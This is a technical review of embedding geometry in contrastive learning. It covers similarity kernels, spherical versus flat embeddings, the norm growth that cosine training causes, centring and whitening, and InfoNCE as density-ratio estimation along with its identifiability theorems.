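In a flat plane, a ring isn't the best way to spread out ten class points. Even if they had to stay within distance one of the origin, moving one to the centre and spacing the other nine evenly around the rim, 40 degrees apart, would increase the smallest gap from 0.62 to 0.68. Without that limit, the loss keeps falling as the whole arrangement expands, so the final positions depend partly on where the points started and when training stopped.

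On a plane, no straight line can separate a cluster from all the clusters surrounding it, even if it is distinct from them. On a sphere, as Wang and Isola note, a single flat cut can separate any class that fills its own round cap. A linear classifier can therefore do worse on a flat embedding than on a spherical one, even if both keep the classes equally distinct.

### How far the repulsion reaches

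A negative's push on the anchor is the slope of the kernel at the distance between them, divided by the total weight of all the candidates. The table gives the slopes at τ = 1, before dividing by that total.

| Distance | Gaussian (squared distance) | Exponential (unsquared distance) | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
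| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0067 | 0.015 |

The Gaussian push is the strongest at short range but fades fastest with distance. Both the Gaussian and Cauchy pushes also fall to zero as two points merge, so neither easily separates points that start almost on top of each other. Tokarchuk and colleagues found the same weakening at close range on the sphere for the kernels they tested that use straight-line distance. A kernel that decays exponentially with the angle avoids this because its push is strongest when points are closest.

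The kernels also differ in how strongly they pull positive pairs together. At a distance of 10, the pull is 20 under squared distance, 1 under unsquared distance and 0.2 under the Cauchy kernel. A Cauchy loss can therefore fail to bring a positive pair together if its two points start far apart.

Researchers adopted the Cauchy kernel because of the crowding problem, which arises when a map has far fewer dimensions than the data. In a ten-dimensional ball, 0.1% of the volume lies within half the radius, so most of a point's neighbours are at roughly the same moderate distance from it. In a disc, 25% of the area lies within half the radius, and the outer part is too small to hold all those neighbours at that distance, so they crowd inwards and fill the gaps between clusters.

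With a heavy-tailed kernel such as the Cauchy, close pairs stay close but moderately dissimilar pairs move several times further apart than with a Gaussian, which opens gaps between clusters in a two-dimensional map. A pair's weight falls to half that of a coincident pair at a distance of 0.83 with the Gaussian kernel and 1 with the Cauchy. It falls to 1% at 2.15 with the Gaussian and 9.95 with the Cauchy.

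Böhm and colleagues chose the Cauchy kernel for this reason, following t-SNE, the older mapping method that made it popular. Their main comparison, like the one between SimCLR and t-SimCLR, changes both the constraint and the kernel, so it can't separate their effects.

### The dispute over the ideal distribution

Flat space has no uniform distribution for embeddings to match. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead proposes an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. The method uses no negatives. It pulls together the embeddings of different views of an image by penalising the squared distance between them, and a second term, SIGReg, keeps the whole set from collapsing. SIGReg projects the embeddings onto random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't look like a standard bell curve.

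They consider later tasks that are unknown during training. For linear predictors, they prove that unequal spread across directions increases the error on at least one possible task. A uniform sphere also has equal spread, so this result does not single out the Gaussian. The case for the Gaussian comes from their analysis of predictors that average the labels of nearby points, either within a fixed radius or with a smooth kernel. Among smooth densities over the whole space with a fixed total variance, the Gaussian minimises the main term of the worst-case error for the fixed-radius method, and an upper bound on that error for the kernel method.

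In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison leaves out distributions on surfaces such as the sphere. They also use a nearest-neighbour method that fixes the number of neighbours instead of the radius. In the sparse outskirts of a Gaussian, a neighbourhood must be large to include enough points, and most of those points lie towards the centre, which biases the average. Neighbourhoods on a uniform sphere are symmetrical, so they avoid this bias.

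Under their assumptions, the main error term grows without limit for any smooth positive density on flat space, including the Gaussian. On a closed surface, the uniform distribution minimises it. They prove that the uniform distribution on the sphere is also optimal for linear predictors and for regression with an exponential kernel. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they compare different sets of distributions and partly different predictors.

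The two ideals, a Gaussian distribution and a uniform distribution on the sphere, are also close to each other in high dimensions. Gaussian vectors have uniformly distributed directions, and with 256 outputs the standard deviation of their lengths is only about 4% of the mean. With two outputs it is 52%, so the Gaussian forms a filled disc and the uniform distribution forms a ring.

Nicollier and colleagues' experiments don't produce a clear winner:

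| Test | LeJEPA | SPHERE-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, linear classifier | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet-1K, nearest neighbours | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-100 (ResNet-18), nearest neighbours | 67.6% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet-100 (ViT-Tiny), nearest neighbours | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Galaxy images, nearest neighbours | 70.6% | 68.7% |
| Texture retrieval, mean average precision | 85.5% | 91.8% |

Their theory predicts that the sphere will do better with nearest neighbours. It does much better in texture retrieval, but in the other tests the result depends on the network and the data. Each ImageNet-1K figure comes from a single training run. Most of the tests also use an earlier layer of the network than the one where each method imposes its distribution, so they test the theorems only indirectly. In an earlier abstract, Nicollier and colleagues described SPHERE-JEPA as consistently matching or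 beating LeJEPA on standard benchmarks, but in the revised abstract they call the results competitive.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, question the Gaussian on other grounds. They found that trained LeJEPA embeddings don't have the intended distribution, partly because SIGReg is a weak test. With 64 outputs and batches of 256, they optimised batches to pass the test while using only 32 dimensions, and 90% passed. Increasing the batch size helped, but adding more random directions didn't.

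Das and Chaudhari also object that LeJEPA's two terms conflict. If all views of an image have the same length, the squared-distance term equals that length squared times the disagreement between the views' directions. This term is lowest when ambiguous images get short vectors, but in an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.0% when they also enforced independence, and to 81.0% when they didn't. This is evidence against the full Gaussian target, but their preferred method still encourages uniform directions.

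*UR-JEPA* (2026) encourages the embedding to look like a surface with fewer dimensions than the network has outputs, rather than to fill the available space. This addresses a limit that Wang and Isola had noted for the sphere, which is that no smooth encoder can fill it evenly if the data vary in fewer ways than the space allows.

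## When does distance from the centre mean anything?

Das and Chaudhari's objection to LeJEPA assumed that a vector's length can carry information, for instance that an ambiguous image should get a short vector. How far this holds depends on how length affects the loss. Under the unnormalised dot product, a vector's length directly changes its scores. Under Euclidean similarity, the loss depends on the distances between points, so shifting all the points together changes their lengths but not the loss. Under cosine similarity, the network's output still has a length, but it doesn't affect the loss.

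*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) proved that, for a given set of directions, a cosine loss is exactly the same whatever the norms are. The minimum of the loss therefore can't explain a trained encoder's norms, though the training steps that led to it can.

### Why cosine training lengthens vectors

The cosine gradient is perpendicular to the vector it acts on, so each gradient step makes the vector longer. By Pythagoras, a step of 0.1 from a vector of length 1 gives a length of √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. These small increases add up over many steps.

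The longer a vector gets, the less each step turns it. Draganov and colleagues proved that if both members of a positive pair have length ρ and are an angle φ apart, one step at learning rate γ raises their cosine by less than

2γ sin²φ / ρ²

At length 10, this limit is a hundredth of its value at length 1.

The norm also grows more slowly as it gets larger. If the sideways pull stayed as strong as in the example above, the norm after t steps would be roughly (1 + 0.02t)^(1/4), which is 1.3 after 100 steps and 3.8 after 10,000. By then, each step would turn the vector about one-fourteenth as far as the first step did.

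So it helps to start with short vectors. Draganov and colleagues divided all of a network's initial weights by a constant and relied on weight decay to keep the norms small. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, dividing by 2 raised SimCLR's nearest-neighbour accuracy from 40.5% to 42.8%. The effect was larger for SimSiam, which pulls positives together without negatives. On ImageNet-100, dividing by 8 raised its accuracy from 40.5% to 50.2%.

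The right-angle argument assumes that each embedding moves freely, but training changes the encoder's weights, so a change made for one input also moves the embeddings of others. Atamaniuk (2026), in *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, worked out that the argument is still exact if every item has its own row in a lookup table and each step follows the current gradient, scaled by a single number. In tests on a small hand-built dataset, momentum and the Adam optimiser both broke the right angle. With shared layers, only about 20% of the movements were within 10 degrees of it. Draganov and colleagues saw SimSiam's norms shrink without weight decay, and attribute this to shared weights. Norm growth in a deep encoder is therefore only a tendency, and has to be measured.

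Atamaniuk measured the angle between an item's vector and its movement for an encoder that adds the item's own vector to the output of a shared two-layer network. The median cosine was 0.003 on MovieLens, a set of 32 million film ratings. Two random directions in the same 128 dimensions have a median cosine of 0.06, so high dimension alone doesn't explain why the angles were so close to 90 degrees.

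### Norms as a sign of confidence

If updates lengthen vectors, the inputs that receive the most updates should end up longest. In one of Atamaniuk's lookup-table experiments, an item's frequency in the training data correlated with its vector's final length at 0.66 on MovieLens and 0.63 on Amazon book reviews. With a smaller learning rate, the correlation was practically zero. Every update was still at right angles to the vector, but the total growth was too small to show against the random differences in initial length. In the mixed encoder, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.40. Frequent items received more updates there, and their updates were no larger on average than those of rare items.

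Each training image appears once per epoch, but Draganov and colleagues argue that images differ in how often the network sees others like them. In a simulation with four classes, they trained a small network on 4,000 points and compared each embedding's norm with the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Embeddings in dense regions tended to have larger norms, and those in the densest regions all had norms above about 6. When they made the first class half the data, the second a quarter and so on, the more frequent classes had higher average norms.

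They then looked for the same pattern in SimCLR and SimSiam encoders trained for 512 epochs on CIFAR-10. Norms were highest for the training images, slightly lower for the test images and much lower for images from CIFAR-100. The order reversed, as expected, when they trained on CIFAR-100 instead. They also divided each dataset's embeddings into up to 20 bands by norm. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier rose steadily from the lowest-norm band to the highest, even though the classifier used only the embeddings' directions.

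Norms also correlated with human judgements. About 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and they agreed more often on images with longer embeddings. In a separate set of labels for the training images, the consensus label was more often correct for images with longer embeddings. These are trends across groups of images, and Draganov and colleagues leave open how tightly the norm of a single embedding bounds its chance of error.

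The link between norm and frequency hurts accuracy when classes are unequal in size. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose classes range in size from 5,000 images down to about 130, dividing SimCLR's initial weights by 3 raised accuracy after 500 epochs from 56.5% to 61.1%. On the balanced version, accuracy rose only from 85.2% to 87.0%. Multiplying each gradient by the embedding's norm, which directly cancels the slowdown caused by large norms, raised accuracy on an unbalanced CIFAR-100 from 24.3% to 29.1%. Training with the same correction failed to converge on ImageNet-100.

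Ahnouch and Elaachak's results suggest that norms in large pretrained encoders should be interpreted with some caution. They ran 5,000 photographs through six image encoders, including several versions of CLIP. In all six, images with many close neighbours tended to have longer vectors, but the rank correlation between norm and distance to neighbours ranged from −0.66 to −0.09. The order of the images by norm also differed between encoders, with an average rank correlation of only 0.18.

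A low norm doesn't reliably mark an image as foreign to a chosen collection either. When Ahnouch and Elaachak used everyday photographs from COCO as the reference, a random image from one of five other collections had a longer CLIP vector than a random COCO image only 16% of the time. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, the outside image had the longer vector 77% of the time. CIFAR's tiny pictures are probably unusual compared with CLIP's training data, whichever collection is the reference. The norm would then reflect how familiar an image is relative to that training data, which is also how Draganov and colleagues used it.

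Training may cause norms to reflect more than frequency. *Optimization Dynamics Imprint Semantic Specificity in Contrastive Embedding Norms* (2026) attributes a link between norm and semantic specificity (how narrow or general an input's content is) to the optimisation process itself. It concerns the same puzzle of why norms carry information even though losses like the cosine one don't depend on scale.

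### When the norm enters the loss

In SimCLR, which uses cosine similarity, longer vectors indicate more familiar inputs. Under the dot product, this relationship can be reversed. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) found that the norm of a word's vector reflects how informative the word is, after a correction for word frequency. In language models, frequent tokens have markedly shorter vectors than rare ones, according to earlier work cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026).

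Feng and Watanabe studied when it helps to include vector norms in the similarity score. They compared cosine similarity, the dot product, and two intermediate versions, one that scales only the query to length one and one that scales only the document. For a fixed query, the query's norm multiplies every document's score by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking, but a document's norm can move that document up or down. During training, the query's norm acts like a separate temperature for each query, so at τ = 0.05, a query of length 2 trains as if the temperature were 0.025.

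The table gives their scores on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests from subject areas outside the training data. Higher scores mean that relevant documents rank nearer the top. Contriever and RetroMAE had already been pretrained for retrieval, while Qwen3 is a general language model.

| Model and training | Cosine | Dot product | Only query scaled | Only document scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
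| Contriever, fine-tuned | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| RetroMAE, fine-tuned | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 82,000 examples | 42.6 | 15.4 | 29.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 503,000 examples | 44.8 | 13.4 | 21.1 | 45.3 |
| Contriever from random weights | 24.4 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 21.1 |

Keeping norms helps the two retrieval models. The largest relative gain came on BRIGHT, where matching questions to documents takes reasoning. Fine-tuned Contriever scored 7.4 there under cosine and 12.7 when only the query was scaled to unit length. On tests close to the training data, the same change raised the score only from 57.0 to 57.5. Feng and Watanabe suggest that document norms capture something general, such as how specific or dense a text is, that carries over to new subjects.

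The lower rows show how much this depends on the starting point. Without retrieval pretraining, the full dot product does far worse than cosine, and six times as many examples don't close the gap. With Qwen3, the version that scales only documents to unit length does slightly better than cosine, but it ranks documents by angle alone, so its advantage must come from the query norms' effect on training. Restoring norms can therefore help in two separate ways, and only one of them means that the length of a document's embedding is informative to users.

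Feng and Watanabe tested six kinds of task and found gains in retrieval, recommendation and few-shot classification, which sorts new inputs into classes after a handful of examples. There, scaling one side beat both cosine similarity and the usual Euclidean method, which assigns an input to the class with the nearest average. Cosine did better on the other three tasks, which were judging whether two sentences mean the same, matching images with captions in CLIP, and filling in missing facts in a knowledge graph.

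The proposed explanation for the division is that the two inputs are interchangeable in some tasks but not in others. A query and a document have different roles, but two sentences compared for similarity should get the same score in either order. Normalising only one of the vectors makes the score depend on the order, so this argument rules out one-sided normalisation for symmetrical tasks. It doesn't rule out the ordinary dot product, which is also symmetrical, so cosine's advantage over the dot product needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that under the dot product, a vector can score higher with a longer neighbour than with an exact copy of itself.

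### Euclidean distance has no built-in centre

Shifting every embedding by the same vector doesn't change a Euclidean loss, so the loss doesn't determine where the origin lies. Many networks end by adding a constant vector, called a bias, to every output. If one encoder produces all the embeddings, this bias shifts them all equally, so its gradient under a Euclidean loss is zero. The origin's position relative to the points then depends on the network's initialization, its other weights and any weight decay.

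The choice of centre can reverse the order of points ranked by distance. For example, the points 0, 1, 2 and 9 on a line have a mean of 3. The first three are at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the origin, but 3, 2 and 1 from the mean.

The mean is a more principled centre than the origin because it moves with the points, but its position depends on which points are in the sample. Suppose two tight clusters sit 10 units apart. If they have the same number of points, each is 5 units from the mean. If one has 90% of the points, it is 1 unit from the mean and the other is 9 units away. The smaller cluster is farther from the mean only because it has fewer points. Sampling more of them would move the mean towards it, while the clusters stayed 10 units apart.

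This problem affects the class-dependent norms in t-SimCNE, Böhm and colleagues' method for making two-dimensional maps, and the distances from the origin in EuCLIP, Chou and Alam's Euclidean version of CLIP. A radial pattern in such an embedding is more convincing if it remains when distances are measured from the mean or median instead of the origin, or if the loss contains a term that depends on the origin.

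Recentring matters for cosine-trained encoders too. Suppose most embeddings lie near (10,0). A typical input at (10,1) is 10.0 units from the origin, farther than an unusual one at (8,4), which is 8.9 units away. Measured from (10,0), the typical input is 1 unit away and the unusual one is 4.5 units away.

Ahnouch and Elaachak found such a reversal in real encoders after whitening, which moves the mean to zero and then rescales the axes so that every direction has equal variance. Typical images had long vectors before whitening and short ones after. The length of an image's whitened vector had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.93 with the image's distance to its neighbours, whereas the correlation for the original vector's length was negative.

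Being far from the centre had opposite meanings in the same encoder depending on the preprocessing, in large part because whitening rescales the directions. In the larger CLIP model, the 95 directions with the most variance account for 66% of the average squared distance from the mean before whitening and 12% afterwards. The whitened norm therefore mostly measures variation in the other 673 directions, where the original embedding varied little.

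### Thin shells without a contrastive loss

High dimension alone can put points at nearly equal distances from the centre, even without a loss that puts them on a sphere, because large and small coordinates nearly balance out in every vector. If each of d coordinates is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the squared norm is the sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). With 768 coordinates, the mean is 768 and the standard deviation is about 39. Taking the square root gives norms of about 27.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, or 2.6% of the mean.

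This cloud is densest at its centre, but hardly any of the volume is there. In a 768-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 99.96% of the volume.

The other points also form a thin shell around a typical point of the same cloud, at a distance of about 39.2 units with a standard deviation of 0.9. A narrow peak in a histogram of distances is therefore weak evidence that the chosen centre is special.

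In the six encoders that Ahnouch and Elaachak tested, the standard deviation of the raw norms was between 2% and 7% of the mean. DINOv2 had the narrowest spread. It is an image model trained without an InfoNCE loss, using self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. Its final layer standardises the scale of each output, which can produce a shell by itself.

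Researchers disagree about whether contrastive training makes embeddings Gaussian. Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026) argue in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* that it does, and derive the result in two settings. Ahnouch and Elaachak accept that individual coordinates look close to normal, but object that this is weak evidence about the norm, which depends on all the coordinates together. In their reading, one derivation assumes that the embeddings lie in a thin shell, and the other adds a penalty that already favours Gaussian norms.

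Their measurements support the objection. After whitening, the norms in the larger CLIP model had a standard deviation of 3.92, compared with 0.65 for Gaussian data of the same size under the same procedure. Across the six encoders, the spread was about six to eight times as wide as for a Gaussian. The coordinates of an image tend to be large together or small together, so the norms vary more than they would if the coordinates were independent.

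### Normalising after training

Some users train an embedding model without scaling its vectors to unit length and then compare them by cosine similarity. This discards whatever the model learned to encode in the norms. Feng and Watanabe measured the effect on a Contriever model trained with only the query vectors scaled. It scored 33.4 when the ranking used document norms and 27.3 when it ignored them.

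The opposite mismatch is to train with cosine and then rank by dot product, which lets norms that weren't trained for the task affect the ranking. In Atamaniuk's lookup-table experiment on Amazon books, the most frequent 1% of items filled 6% of the top 100 recommendations under cosine ranking and 60% when the ranking used the raw norms.

If an embedding was trained with Euclidean distance, scaling its vectors to length one also makes the result depend on the origin, which the loss does not fix. Two clusters at (2,0) and (4,0) have a cosine of 1, and scaling moves both to the same point. Shifting the whole embedding three units to the left puts them at (−1,0) and (1,0), with a cosine of −1.

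Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found a related freedom in recommender models trained with dot products. Such a model gives each user a vector a and each item a vector b and predicts their match as a·b. Multiply the first coordinate of every item vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user vector by 3. Each product of coordinates is unchanged, so all the predictions are too. In matrix form, with users as the rows of A, items as the rows of B and D any diagonal matrix of positive numbers,

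(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

If the training objective, including any penalty on large values, depends only on this product, its value is the same for every D, but the cosines between items change. Items at (1,1) and (1,−1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3,1) and (3,−1), with a cosine of 0.8, and tripling the second gives −0.8. The model's recommendations are identical in all three cases, so the item cosines are arbitrary. If the objective instead penalised the lengths of the user and item vectors separately, its value would depend on D.

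Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the training objective rather than cosine similarity. If training keeps every item vector at length one, as in SimCLR and CLIP, rescaling by D would normally move some items off the unit sphere. Bouhsine agrees that normalising after training doesn't solve the problem, because the optimiser has already arrived at some D, which affects the angles.

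Bouhsine claims to prove that the constraint removes every rescaling, which is slightly too strong because changes in different coordinates can cancel. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by 1.2 and the second by 0.75 keeps items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) at length one but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.44. With enough items pointing in varied directions, only rotations satisfy the constraint, and they leave all cosines unchanged. Bouhsine's reply therefore holds for realistic catalogues.

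The freedom to rescale coordinates that Steck and colleagues describe also requires two separate sets of vectors, so that one can shrink where the other grows. If a single encoder produces both sides of every comparison, multiplying a coordinate by 3 multiplies its contribution to the dot product by 9, which changes the loss. Cosines from such a model still omit the norms it learned, but this rescaling can't make them arbitrary.

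## What does each choice assume about the data?

Steck and colleagues found cosines that were arbitrary because the training objective didn't determine them. InfoNCE constrains similarities more. At its minimum, the similarity between an anchor and a candidate measures how much more likely the candidate is to be the anchor's positive than one of its negatives. An encoder can reach that minimum only if its similarity function can express these likelihoods, so choosing the function means assuming something about the data.

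### Similarity as a density ratio

Take an anchor x and a shuffled list of candidates, one of which is the positive. Let p(y|x) be the probability density of the anchor's positives at y, and q(y|x) the density of its negatives. If candidate yᵢ is the positive, the density of the whole list is p(yᵢ|x) times q(yⱼ|x) for every other candidate. Dividing by the product of q over all the candidates, which is the same whichever one is the positive, leaves the ratio r(yᵢ) = p(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x). By Bayes' rule,

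probability that yᵢ is the positive = r(yᵢ) / Σⱼ r(yⱼ)

The softmax in InfoNCE is an estimate of this probability, and the average loss is lowest when the estimate is exact. Write s(x, y) for the similarity between the embeddings of x and y. The estimate is exact for every possible list only if exp(s/τ) is proportional to r. The factor of proportionality can differ between anchors, because it cancels within each comparison. Taking logarithms gives

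s(x, y)/τ = log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) + C(x)

where C(x) can be any function of the anchor alone.

Suppose there are only two candidates. The first is 8 times as likely to appear as a positive as it is to appear as a negative, and the second is twice as likely. The first is then the positive with probability 80%, and at τ = 1 the two similarities should differ by ln 4, or 1.39. The same rule applies to the earlier example of two spots with 10% overlap. A candidate at the anchor's own spot was 9 times as likely to be the positive as one at the other spot, so the squared distance between the spots had to be ln 9, or 2.20, which is a distance of 1.48.

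Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) prove the result in *InfoNCE* for any number of negatives, provided that positives and negatives can both occur anywhere in the space. If positives never occur where negatives do, the ratio is infinite and no cosine can match it, which also shows why the cosine loss has a floor.

Schneider and colleagues prove the same formula for unlimited negatives in the supplement to their CEBRA paper. They also show that the loss is convex in the similarity, so it has no false minima when the similarity can take any values, though it can still have them as a function of a network's weights. At the minimum, the loss minus the logarithm of the number of negatives equals minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of positives and negatives. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another.

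The choice of negatives therefore matters as much as the choice of positives. Any property that has the same distribution among positives and negatives cancels out of the ratio. If all of an anchor's negatives came from the same mathematics problem as the anchor, the problem's topic would cancel, and encoding it would not reduce the loss. Harrasse and colleagues also took negatives from other problems, so the topic helps identify the positive.

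### The distribution that fits each similarity

To see what this implies about the data, suppose that a few hidden variables produce each input, such as the position and colour of an object in a photograph. Let u be the anchor's hidden variables and v the candidate's. If different hidden values always produce different inputs, the density ratio is the same for hidden variables as for inputs, because converting from one to the other multiplies p and q by the same factor. If the negatives are also uniform over the hidden space, q is constant, and the formula becomes

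p(v|u) ∝ exp( s(u, v)/τ )

for each anchor. The similarity function is then a model of how the hidden variables change between an anchor and its positive.

With cosine similarity, the hidden variables lie on the unit sphere and the positives follow

p(v|u) ∝ exp(κ u·v), with κ = 1/τ

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a round bump on the sphere centred on u. A larger concentration κ makes the bump narrower. With negative squared distance, the positives follow a normal distribution centred on u with the same standard deviation σ in every direction:

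p(v|u) ∝ exp( −‖v − u‖²/(2σ²) ), with σ² = τ/2

On the unit sphere, ‖v − u‖² equals 2 − 2u·v, so the normal distribution's exponent, −‖v − u‖²/(2σ²), becomes (u·v − 1)/σ². The normal distribution restricted to the sphere is therefore a von Mises–Fisher distribution with κ = 1/σ². The two similarities assume the same kind of change between u and v, but they differ in their support, the set of values the hidden variables can take, which is a closed sphere for cosine and a region of flat space for squared distance.

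The negatives can be uniform only if that region is bounded. When the anchor is near the boundary, part of the bell curve falls outside the region, and the rest has to be scaled up so that the total probability is still one. This correction depends only on the anchor, so C absorbs it.

The unsquared distance assumes a density proportional to exp(−‖v − u‖/τ), which has a sharper peak and longer tails. It suits hidden variables that usually change very little but occasionally jump.

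The temperature τ is part of the assumption only for cosine similarity, which compares embeddings on a sphere, because a Euclidean encoder can compensate for a change in temperature by rescaling the embedding. On a circle, cosine similarity with τ = 0.1 assumes that the hidden angle typically changes by about 19 degrees from an anchor to its positive.

### What the theorems recover

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma et al., 2021) gives conditions under which an encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers the hidden variables. The theorem for cosine similarity assumes that the hidden variables are uniform on a sphere, positives follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, and different hidden values give different inputs. The encoder must be smooth and flexible enough to reach the minimum with unlimited negatives. The temperature must match the distribution's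 concentration, unless the encoder can learn the radius of its output sphere. Under these conditions, the embedding is a rotated or mirrored copy of the hidden sphere, possibly rescaled.

The proof has three steps. With unlimited negatives, minimising the loss makes the distribution implied by the encoder equal to the true distribution of positives. The dot product of every pair of hidden points must then be the same in the embedding, up to a common factor. Only rotations and reflections preserve all the dot products on a sphere.

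A second theorem assumes that the hidden variables are uniform over a convex body, a bounded region without dents or holes, such as a box, and that the density of the positives decays exponentially in the same distance that the loss uses. The embedding is then an affine copy of the hidden variables, meaning a linear transformation plus a shift. A separate lemma extends the theorem to squared distance, which isn't strictly a distance because going from 0 to 2 directly gives 4, while going through 1 gives only 1 + 1 = 2. For ordinary or squared Euclidean distance, the proof also shows that all distances keep their proportions, so the copy can be rotated, mirrored, shifted or resized but not sheared.

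Neither theorem identifies individual variables, since a rotated embedding fits equally well. A third theorem recovers each variable separately, apart from its order, sign and scale, if the distance is something like the sum of absolute differences along the axes. Rotating the points (0,0) and (1,0) by 45 degrees increases this distance between them from 1 to 1.41, so the loss depends on the direction of the axes.

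Schneider and colleagues also ask the less demanding question of whether two training runs agree. With dot-product similarity, two encoders that both minimise the loss differ only by a linear transformation, provided that the data and embeddings vary in enough directions. This holds with a limited number of negatives and without assuming any particular distribution for the hidden variables. But a linear transformation can stretch and shear, so this result alone doesn't guarantee that the runs agree on angles. For unsquared distance and a single encoder, Schneider and colleagues again state that the runs agree up to a linear transformation, but their proof gives a map that preserves distances and may include a shift.

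The assumptions needed to recover the hidden variables depend on how positives are chosen. If positives are nearby moments in a recording, the conditions of Zimmermann and colleagues apply, and the embedding recovers the hidden variables up to an affine transformation. These conditions require the data to cover the hidden space evenly, which fails if, for example, an animal spends most of its time at one end of a track. If positives are moments with similar values of a recorded label, such as the animal's position, the researcher chooses the distribution of positives and can make it fit the similarity function. The embedding is then guaranteed to reproduce the label, so a shape in such a map of brain activity may come from the label.

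### Simulations with the wrong assumptions

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much a mismatch matters. They generated ten-dimensional hidden variables, scrambled them with a random invertible network and trained an encoder on the scrambled data. They then measured how well a linear regression on the embedding predicted the hidden variables, where 100% is a perfect prediction. Regression directly on the scrambled data scored between 62% and 68%. Only the first row of the table satisfies all the conditions of a theorem.

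| Hidden variables | Change from anchor to positive | Encoder's assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on sphere | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 1 | Sphere, κ = 1 | 99.4% |
| Uniform on sphere | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | Sphere, κ = 1 | 99.9% |
| Uniform on sphere | Laplace | Sphere, κ = 1 | 99.9% |
| Uniform in box | Normal | Unbounded space, normal | 99.6% |
| Uniform in box | Laplace | Unbounded space, normal | 99.6% |
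| Normal, unbounded | Normal | Unbounded space, normal | 98.8% |
| Laplace, unbounded | Normal | Unbounded space, normal | 98.1% |

The mismatches made little difference, and some mismatched encoders scored higher than the matched one. A likely reason is that κ = 1 gives a very broad distribution in ten dimensions. Its positives have an average cosine of 0.10 with their anchors, compared with 0.63 for κ = 10, so each pair carries less information about the hidden variables.

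The scores stayed high as the hidden variables became moderately more concentrated around one point. The scores fell sharply once the hidden variables were more concentrated around that point than positives were around their anchors, because positives and negatives then looked alike.

Unlike the tests above, Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with 3DIdent combined a box with a spherical embedding. 3DIdent is a set of 250,000 computer-generated pictures of an object under a spotlight. Ten hidden variables, uniform over a box, set the object's position and rotation, the colours and the lighting. An encoder restricted to a box scored 96.7%, one with unbounded outputs scored 96.4%, and one restricted to the sphere scored 65.7%. The spherical encoder's score fell to 45.5% when the pairs were altered copies of the same picture, as in SimCLR.

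The drop from 96.7% to 65.7% is the best evidence here that the support matters more than the exact form of the change, but it may overstate the effect of curvature. In the theory, the encoder has as many outputs as there are hidden variables. If that was also true in this test, the sphere had only nine dimensions for ten variables. Losing one of the ten variables completely would lower the score by about 10 points, so the missing dimension probably explains only part of the drop. Repeating the test with an eleventh output would separate the effect of the missing dimension from that of curvature.

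The form of the change matters more for recovering individual variables. The scores here are based on the correlation between each recovered variable and its true counterpart. In unbounded space, an encoder that correctly assumed a Laplace distribution scored 98.6%, while one that correctly assumed a normal distribution scored only 58.3%, as expected if rotations leave its loss unchanged. Restricting the second encoder to a box raised its score to 99.8%, because the box's sides fix the axes.

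The same difference appeared in pedestrian outlines from real videos, where usually only a few hidden variables change much between nearby frames. With unbounded outputs and frames 0.05 seconds apart on average, the Laplace version scored 77.1% and the normal version 58.3%.

### Variables that change by different amounts

Both cosine similarity and squared distance treat all directions alike, but the changes in real pairs are rarely so even. Cropping a photograph may change an object's position a lot and its colour hardly at all. Rusak and colleagues model this on the sphere by giving each hidden variable its own weight λᵢ:

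p(v|u) ∝ exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ)² )

A high weight means that the variable changes little. Equal weights give the von Mises–Fisher distribution again.

With squared distance and unbounded outputs, an encoder can handle unequal weights without any change to the loss by stretching each variable by the square root of its weight. If one variable typically changes by 0.1 between anchor and positive and another by 0.5, stretching the first five times as much as the second makes the changes equal. Distances in the embedding then measure change relative to each variable's typical change. A long axis may therefore belong to a variable that changes unusually little within pairs, even if its overall range is ordinary.

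This solution doesn't work on the sphere because stretching a sphere turns it into an ellipsoid. Rusak and colleagues instead put the weights into the loss and let training adjust them, a method they call AnInfoNCE. They prove that it recovers the hidden variables up to rotations and reflections among variables with equal weights.

Simulations with ten hidden variables gave five of them a weight of 5 and varied the weight of the other five. With that second weight at 25, for example, typical changes in the two groups differ by a factor of only about 2.2. Ordinary InfoNCE recovered almost nothing about the more changeable variables, while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups well. On images of handwritten digits generated from ten variables with weights between 5 and 50, AnInfoNCE scored 99.7% and InfoNCE 77.4%.

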